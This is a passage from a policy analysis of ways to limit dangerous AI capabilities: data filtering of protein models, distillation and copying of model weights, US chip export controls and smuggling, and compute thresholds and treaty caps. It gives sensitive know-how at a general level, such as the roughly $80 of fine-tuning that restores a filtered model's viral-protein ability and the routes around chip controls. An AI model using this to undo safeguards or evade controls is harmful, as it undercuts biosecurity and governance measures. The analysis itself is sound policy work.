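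Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering by training protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on all others, and the gap on viral proteins widened as the models grew. When predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models improved only 36% as much from the smallest model to the largest as the unfiltered models did, compared with 99% as much for other proteins. The protection was uneven across viruses, with most of the drop in performance coming from a single family.

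Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing sequences restored its performance on viral proteins and slightly worsened its performance on non-viral ones. This took at most about $80 of chip time, less than half a percent of the compute used in pretraining. The cost of recovery rose with model size, so a much larger model might be better protected, but the cost was rising from almost nothing.

An attacker can also find the excluded data more easily here than with *Deep Ignorance*. Dangerous knowledge in text is scattered and takes an expert to recognise, while public databases hold viral sequences in a standard format, labelled by virus. Leaving these sequences out of a model's training data therefore does little to stop someone who can download them.

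### The cost to science and proposals for tiered access

Vaccine research needs much of the same knowledge as weapons research, so a filter that works will hinder some legitimate scientists. How much is in dispute, partly because the usual tests measure it poorly. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in ordinary chemistry and biology at their chosen setting, but more aggressive filtering did the most damage to those subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, plain document filtering did about a third as much damage to biology as to medicine, the subject it was meant to remove, and hardly any to general knowledge.

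Average scores can also obscure which users filtering affects most. A virologist studying a filtered family of viruses loses most of what the model could have offered her, even though a student taking a biology exam may notice no difference. Supporters of filtering can argue that such specialists are few and identifiable, so developers could give them access another way.

Shilov and colleagues propose offering two versions of a model, one that keeps the removable weights for trusted users, such as medical researchers, and one without them for everyone else. EleutherAI's proposal uses filtering's best-known weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use facts in its prompt. It suggests that a company could connect the model to a database of hazardous knowledge only when a vetted scientist is using it. Both proposals are practical for a company that runs its own model. For open-weight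 models, the developer would have to keep the full version or the database private, and one leak would be permanent.

Other proposals would control the data itself. Maiwald and colleagues favour this approach because fine-tuning a model on the sequences left out of training is so cheap. In early 2026, biosecurity researchers including Jassi Pannu proposed in *Science* a system of "biosecurity data levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would remain open, with stricter access to data from which a model could learn more about the dangerous properties of viruses.

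Much of the relevant data is already public, and nobody can recall the copies. Vetting could slow research during an outbreak, when scientists most need to share data quickly, and could exclude researchers at small institutions or in poorer countries. If only some countries adopted the rules, developers elsewhere could still train on the same kind of data.

The case for tiered access is stronger for data that nobody has collected yet. A virus's sequence alone gives little information about how the virus behaves, so better predictions will probably need new laboratory measurements. The laboratories and funders responsible for those measurements could restrict access before any copies spread. The restrictions would have to work almost perfectly, though, because anyone who obtained a leaked dataset could train an open-weight model on it at very little cost.

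## Copying and distilling finished models

Once a developer has trained a capable model, others can get its capabilities without repeating the training. They can run a copy of its weights or train their own model on its outputs. Both cost far less than the original training run, so a limit that keeps almost everyone from training such a model may do little to keep them from having one.

### Running a copy

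Training a frontier model takes thousands of times as many chips as running it, mainly because the developer has to process trillions of tokens within months. Someone who only runs the model can process one question at a time, and needs just enough chips to hold the weights in memory.

Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about 1 terabyte. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, is somewhat larger. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives it 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. About 20 Nvidia H100 chips or six of the newer B300s could hold the weights. They also fit on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit internet connection can transmit them in a little over three hours.

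### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original form, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Suppose a text reads "She poured the tea into the" and the next word is "cup". Ordinary pretraining would train the student only to predict "cup". A teacher might give "cup" 60%, "mug" 25% and "pot" 5%, so the student learns from one sentence that several words would fit and roughly how likely each one is.

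Companies that sell access to a model usually return only its text, so outsiders train their own models on its written answers. (Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers the word "distillation" inaccurate for this, but the term is still used.) Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because they give the student model a target for every token of the solution, whereas reinforcement learning only marks the whole attempt right or wrong. The teacher model can also grade the student's attempts and write new practice problems.

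DeepSeek ran a well-documented experiment of this kind in January 2025, fine-tuning several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on text generated by its reasoning model R1. GPQA, in the last column, is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | Active parameters | Training compute before distillation (10^24 FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 4.0 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
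| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 3.5 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 1.6 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 0.8 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.2 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The compute figures for R1 and the 14B student are Epoch AI's estimates. The others are calculated as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the 18 trillion tokens on which Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 family.

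The distillation itself took very little compute. Epoch AI estimates that it required around 4 billion tokens of text, and training the 14B student on that text once takes about 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP. One H100 running at half its peak speed could do this in eight days. Including the compute R1 used to generate the text roughly doubles the total. Epoch AI's estimates imply that turning DeepSeek's base model V3 into R1 took about a thousand times that total.

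DeepSeek also trained the 32B base model directly with RL, for over 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version, so training on the teacher's worked solutions improved the model more than RL did.

However, distillation did not replace pretraining. Before distillation, the 32B student had already used nearly as much compute as its teacher, and the 14B student 40% as much. R1 mostly taught them a way of reasoning, which they applied to knowledge they already had. The much smaller 1.5B student still solves 84% of the MATH problems but gets only 34% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. A small model can learn algebra from worked examples, but it doesn't have the capacity to store everything its teacher knows about chemistry.

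Epoch AI's essay concludes, on thin evidence, that distillation might reduce the compute needed across a broad range of abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. One piece of evidence is that people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini in only about 56% of comparisons, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse at recalling facts. Distilled models may also do better on well-known benchmarks than in other work. A developer that wants a model to work well as an agent probably still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

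One comparison in Epoch AI's data is consistent with distillation reducing the compute needed several-fold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used an estimated one-eleventh of GPT-5's compute and scored 148 on the capabilities index in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. If better methods reduce the compute needed tenfold a year, they account for a factor of about three over that period. Distillation could account for much of the remaining factor of nearly four, but so could better engineering or an error in the estimate of GPT-5's compute, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

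### Accusations of distillation between companies

Companies routinely distill their own models, and open-weight models make it easy to distill another company's. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). The dispute is about Chinese developers training on the outputs of closed American models without permission.

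In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed about 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic said the developers mostly sought Claude's abilities in coding, tool use and reasoning through long tasks, and that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in RL. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Also in February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

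Accusations of distillation grew over the year. In July, White House science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). OpenAI's president thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had also used OpenAI's models, but on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). By then, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude and described one campaign by Alibaba of 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

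China's Ministry of Commerce responded on the industry's behalf in July, rejecting the charge and arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September, the ministry called the American claims groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Alibaba did not respond to a June request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

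Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, and outsiders can't check its logs. Still, a good deal of unauthorised distillation probably took place, since two rival companies and several US agencies have alleged it. It is less clear how much it helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure its role in China's wider AI sector.

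Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. If the other campaigns' exchanges were about as long, DeepSeek's 150,000 would total just over 1 billion tokens, well short of the 4 billion used to train the models distilled from R1, and Alibaba's 151 million would total over a trillion. DeepSeek's tokens might have improved a model in a few areas, while Alibaba's would be enough to affect almost everything a model does.

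### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can copy an open-weight model, so a capability stays with the companies that first developed it for roughly as long as open models take to match the best closed ones.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study. It rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score higher than the earlier leading model. The average difference was 8 points on the index.

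Lags in hacking ability matter more for security, because defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model did about as well on short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier.

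| Measure | Lag of open-weight models | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | May 2026 |
| AISI's hacking tests | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
| Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test of visual reasoning | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

The last two results come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Open models' true lag behind closed ones is probably somewhat longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, which none of the comparisons include.

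Kimi K3 is too large for a home computer, but smaller models fit. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, the lag was 6 or 7 months on three benchmarks and 12 months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The 12-month figure may be more realistic, because developers often tune small models for benchmarks. The measurement is more than a year old, and the best models have improved quickly since.

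### Barnett's argument for acting before training

Barnett argues that a government that wants to prevent a dangerous capability has to act before anyone trains a model that has it. If a developer trained such a model and agreed to delete it, other governments could not reliably confirm the deletion, because ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves further copies along the way. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole process would not prove that every copy was deleted, because someone could have recovered the weights from physical signals the chips give off. The developer would be in the best position to do this.

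Nuclear disarmament is easier to verify in this respect. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, inspectors could compare the uranium it declared with its production records. Copying a model file doesn't use up any material, so inspectors would have no equivalent total to check.

If nobody can confirm that a model has been deleted, governments have to make sure that nobody is running it, which means watching every cluster with enough memory to hold it. Barnett would have them monitor the developer's use of its chips as soon as such a model exists, but a copy might already be elsewhere. He considers it far easier to prevent the training. He also wants governments to act early, because nobody can say beforehand exactly what a model will be able to do. Governments would then forbid some models that would have turned out to be harmless.

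The case for acting before training is very strong for open-weight models, which thousands of people may download in the first days. It is weaker for a closed model that its developer guards carefully. An intelligence agency could still use a secret copy on one rack of chips to find software flaws, but someone who wanted thousands of copies to do AI research would need a large cluster. Barnett accepts that dangerous uses requiring that much inference might be feasible only on clusters that inspectors already monitor. The case therefore depends partly on whether the feared capability is dangerous when only a few copies are running.

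### Whether followers slow down with the leader

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse models and algorithms to steal. This is their reply to the common objection that if one country imposed limits, its rivals would carry on.

A simple calculation suggests that this is partly right. Suppose leaders and followers both gain 16 points a year on the capabilities index, close to the recent rate, and the followers are 8 points behind. The leaders then stop for a year. The followers catch up after six months, still learning from the leaders' existing models. If they continue at full speed, the best model in the world at the end of the year is 8 points above today's best, instead of 16. If they slow to half speed because they no longer have better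 models to learn from, it is 4 points above.

In the first case, the whole delay comes from the six months the followers need to catch up, and it would occur even if they had never distilled anything. Their dependence on the leaders matters only after they catch up. The leaders also end the year 4 to 8 points behind. A pause like this could therefore suit a government that wants to delay a capability everywhere, but it would be a poor choice for one that mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival.

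Nobody knows how much the followers would slow down. Anthropic maintains that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). That suggests a follower can make progress without distillation, though more slowly. Chinese developers also run their own RL and have invented methods that American companies can use, including GRPO. It seems possible that they would slow down by half, but not that they would stop completely.

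Leading companies could stop followers from distilling their best models by keeping those models internal or selling them only to selected customers, and this would not slow their own progress. Epoch AI's essay mentions this as one of the limits on distillation. But restricting access would not prevent theft of the weights, and the companies could still develop the capability that a government might want to delay.

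## What chip export controls have shown

US export controls on advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022, are the closest thing to a real test of restricting compute. Because they apply only to China, which was already behind, they offer some evidence about delaying a rival but much less about a limit that applies to everyone.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It was meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule required a licence to export chips that exceeded limits on both their speed and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data more slowly, and sold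 it legally in China.

In October 2023, the department extended the limits to the H800. It also began requiring a licence to send restricted chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips would stay in another country. (*More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade-law summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes both changes.) Nvidia then designed a slower chip, the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States restricted that chip in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US government lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports itself.

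Policy also loosened in other ways. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. That November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and replaced it with case-by-case review.

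The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had generally been free to rent restricted chips in other countries. Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. Most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. The rule's stated aim, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, whereas the 2022 rule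 referred to weapons and surveillance.

### The gaps in compute and capability

Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, but their best models are only months behind. The compute estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The capability estimates come from Epoch AI's index, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), and Britain's AI Security Institute, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*.

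| Comparison | Estimate | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI compute has gone since 2022 | 72% to the US, about 10% to China | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Compute produced by Huawei in 2026 | Less than 4% of Nvidia's | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger | 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Chinese lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI, data to December 2025 |
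| Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro across five subjects | About 8 months | CAISI, May 2026 |
| Lag of two Chinese open models in hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for open models through most of 2025 | Clark, July 2026 |

One American company, OpenAI, has nearly as much compute as all of China. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that China had the computing power of roughly 2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million.

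The measured capability gap depends heavily on the choice of test. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro would put it only about two months behind, but CAISI included tests that are not public. V4 Pro scored within three points of GPT-5.5, then a leading American model, on mathematics contests. It scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, and 32% to 71% on a set of hacking challenges. CAISI estimates that, overall, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

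This also helps explain the much smaller gap in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in which the state newspaper China Daily puts Chinese models only about 3% behind, the lowest figure on record. When two models both score above 90% on a test, the difference between their scores has to be small, however many months separate them.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, the following month. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was

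C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI gives almost the same figure, 3.4 × 10^24, and puts R1 at 4.0 × 10^24 including V3.

DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800 chips for about 57 days, or 2.788 million chip-hours. Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips and was no more capable, as Sanderson and colleagues point out. DeepSeek's numbers, which some people doubted, are consistent with one another. To perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, the chips would have had to run at a third of their peak 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for pretraining.

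DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, with chip-hours priced at $2 each, though many news reports treated it as the price of building a rival to ChatGPT. DeepSeek stated that it had left out earlier research and its experiments with designs, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries and assumes the chips were rented. Buying the cluster at $30,000 a chip, for example, would have cost about $61 million. The missing experiments may well have cost more than the run itself, since Epoch AI finds that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, spend much more on compute for experiments than for final training runs. DeepSeek later put the extra training for R1 at $294,000, excluding the cost of V3.

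DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money, in a remark that Sanderson and colleagues quote. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less training compute than the leading closed models, and promised to use more in future.

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on Nvidia H800 chips, which were legal to sell in China until late 2023. The model is often cited as the main evidence that export controls failed, but it is better evidence that the first rule set its limits in the wrong place. Restricting the speed of the links between chips did little good because engineers could write software to work around slower links.

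### Chinese models in late 2026

The strongest claims of parity followed the announcement of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages and other user interfaces. Moonshot's own comparison showed more modest results, with Kimi K3 doing better than GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and better than Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01.

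Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking in the government tests reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting known software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average. Still, it completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, and it was clearly better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier.

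Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and Zhipu's GLM-5.4 followed in November. Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a review by China's state news agency, emphasises efficiency, reporting that Qwen4-Max uses 35% fewer tokens than its predecessor when reasoning at length and that the average cost of a task has fallen by about 60%. American developers had also advanced by then. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months.

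### Whether the controls failed or worked

Those who think the controls failed can point to how capable Chinese models have become. According to DW (2026), China has gone from as much as five years behind to a few months behind despite the restrictions. The controls may also have strengthened the industry they were meant to hold back. In testimony to a US House committee, Chan described an aggressive Chinese push for semiconductor self-sufficiency and a focus on efficiency and adoption, partly because large-scale compute is hard to get.

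The opposing view is that the controls have succeeded in keeping China behind, though they were never likely to stop it from building capable models. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Like Liang, Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu, has sounded worried, saying that the gap may be widening, as Epoch AI reports. Smuggled chips can also sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would hardly pay if they could get enough chips legally.

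Whether China has good models is an unrealistic test of the controls. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2,048 chips, and no border control could keep so few out of a country that imports electronics on China's scale. But if Chinese models continue to lag, that does not show that the controls are the cause. American developers were already ahead in October 2022, and nobody can observe how China would have done with unlimited chips. Money also matters, since the six leading Chinese AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. China also chose to limit its own imports of Nvidia's H20 chips.

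A rough calculation shows how much lag a shortage of compute should produce. Suppose Chinese developers train with a tenth of the compute that American ones use and have equally good methods. (The real gap varies a lot. R1 used about a tenth of a speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth of one for GPT-5.) If training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year and better methods add another factor of ten, effective compute grows fiftyfold a year. The lag is then

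ln(10)/ln(50) ≈ 0.59 years,

or seven months. With methods improving threefold a year it would be ten months, and with sixtyfold improvement it would be five.

That is close to the measured lags, although some of the agreement must be luck, since the calculation leaves out everything Chinese developers learn from American models. The calculation still makes both observations less surprising. A tenfold shortage of compute is severe, but at the current rate of progress it causes a delay of only about seven months. The controls may account for only part of the shortage. If they made it three times worse and lack of money explains the rest, they have caused a little over three months of the delay.

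### Ways around a shortage of chips

The controls are also evidence about a leaky restriction, since developers kept the H800s and H20s they had bought while those chips were legal, and smugglers added many more chips. Epoch AI estimated the smuggled total by scaling up the quantities in indictments and news investigations to allow for undetected cases, and separately by multiplying the likely number of grey-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in China. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

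*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which draws on more recent evidence, gives a higher estimate. It estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China amount to over 1.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, enough power for around a million H100s. It also finds that the server imports China records from Taiwan are worth 75 times the exports Taiwan records to China. Much of that gap is innocent, because China counts goods by where they were made and the figures include ordinary servers. But in 2026 the average price of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia rose to a level that only AI servers would explain.

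A developer with all 660,000 smuggled chips in one place could match the compute of the largest known training run in under three weeks. But sellers have often supplied the chips a few hundred at a time, and a frontier run needs tens of thousands in one network. The controls may therefore do more to keep Chinese developers from assembling very large clusters than to reduce China's total supply. They cannot prevent smaller runs in this way, because a single order can be large enough. One seller described an order of 2,000 chips, about as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

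Renting chips abroad was easier still, and even the November 2026 rule allows some of it. The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At half their peak speed, that many chips would perform 3 × 10^24 FLOP in three months, nearly enough to train another V3. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

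Chinese-made chips have helped China less than their prominence suggests. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but the comparison uses rated speeds and partly reflects a pause in official Nvidia sales. If Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips, its output could fall from under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028. The separate American controls on memory and chipmaking equipment may therefore matter more over several years than the ban on finished chips.

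Published methods and distillation narrow the gap without extra chips. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. The results may be weak because a closed model that refuses to write attacks gives an imitator few examples to learn from. If so, general benchmarks understate how far behind Chinese developers would be on their own.

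### Delaying a rival and limiting everyone

The evidence suggests that a government can gain months on a single rival by restricting chips, even with a good deal of smuggling. The rival's disadvantage is larger than this lag, because a country short of chips can also run fewer copies of its best model. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to use AI to speed up their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

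The delay will last only as long as China is short of chips. By the formula above, a hundredfold gap in compute would double the lag to 14 months. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but export policy has changed direction several times since 2022. TIME points out that China has plenty of electricity, so it could expand its computing capacity quickly if it had more chips.

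Chip export controls did not hold Chinese models below a fixed level of capability. DeepSeek's V3 used less than a sixth of the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier, and scored higher on Epoch AI's index. Chinese models kept improving throughout, and the controls mainly affected how far they trailed the leading models, which were also improving.

China's experience under export controls is a poor guide to whether a worldwide limit could hold at a fixed level, because Chinese developers had stronger American models and proven methods to copy. Enforcing a worldwide limit would also differ from enforcing export controls, which never set a maximum size for a training run and did not require the United States to restrain its own companies or let China inspect them.

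A mutual slowdown would also require China's agreement. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared both to threaten to throttle China's AI development and to give up throttling in exchange for a mutual slowdown. On this view, chip controls would be useful mainly as leverage.

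## Proposals to cap compute, research or pretraining loss

Some laws and proposals, unlike American chip controls, refer directly to the size of a training run, the compute used for research or the quality of a pretrained model. They range from reporting duties to a worldwide ban. All of them become less effective over time, because methods keep improving while a limit is in force.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

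Existing laws use training compute only to decide which developers have extra duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The developer can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception.

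California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting fine-tuning and RL as well as pretraining. Developers of these models have to report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million also have to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, as did President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report large training runs to the federal government. The order also set a much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Training the largest version of the protein model ESM3 took about ten times that much compute, but MegaSyn, the drug-discovery tool that produced toxic molecules in six hours, would have been far below the threshold.

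Each law has a different procedure for changing its threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. In California, a state department will recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Biden's order let the Commerce Department revise the thresholds by itself, which was the quickest of the three methods but also the least durable, since President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office.

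These thresholds quickly became outdated. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-4 but used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

Frequent errors are more acceptable in a threshold that only triggers duties than in a cap, because they don't stop anyone from building a model. If the threshold is too low, some harmless developers have to file paperwork, and if it is too high, regulators learn about a dangerous model late. The laws do specify how to count compute, which any cap would also require.

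### A worldwide ban above 10^24 FLOP

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10^23 FLOP, and anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to register it.

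The cap lies between the compute used to train GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and that used to train DeepSeek-V3, so no frontier developer could legally train a successor to its current models. The limit on further training would also prohibit the long RL run in the earlier example, which took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and so would close much of the gap left by a cap on pretraining alone.

The agreement could not remove capabilities from models already released. Six B300 chips can hold Kimi K3, and together they are only about 14 times as fast as one H100, so their owner might not have to register them. Distillation would also be hard to detect. Training a 14-billion-parameter student on R1's answers took about 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, far less than the amount that would trigger monitoring.

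Registration makes the cap enforceable. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s need 15 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and four years to perform 10^24, so someone with an unregistered cluster would have to run it for four years to break the cap. Better methods would weaken this protection. If they reduced the compute needed for a given capability a hundredfold, which could take one to four years at the rates estimated earlier, the same cluster could produce in 15 days a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. To make that take four years again, governments would have to register every machine at least a sixth as fast as an H100, including some gaming computers.

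Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too. Governments would ban work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would enforce the ban partly through whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Without restrictions on research, the cap satisfies the premise about exclusion when it takes effect but gradually stops satisfying it.

The research ban is also the part people are most likely to evade. Barnett's catalogue of pretraining innovations suggests that about half of them could have come from projects limited to eight H100s, which is half the size of the smallest registered cluster. Inspectors who watched only chips would miss that work. Officials would also have to decide whether, for example, a faster way to train medical models counts as forbidden research. However, most researchers need salaries, colleagues and somewhere to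 publish, and a ban that removed all three would slow research a great deal even if a few carried on in secret. The ban seems more likely to cut research to a fraction of its current speed than to stop it. The cap could then last for many years, though governments would probably have to lower it from time to time.

Verification tools are not ready either. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres run again for permitted uses. Training spread over many sites would also be harder to detect than training in one large data centre. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken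 it and that the political will does not yet exist.

### Aguirre's higher caps

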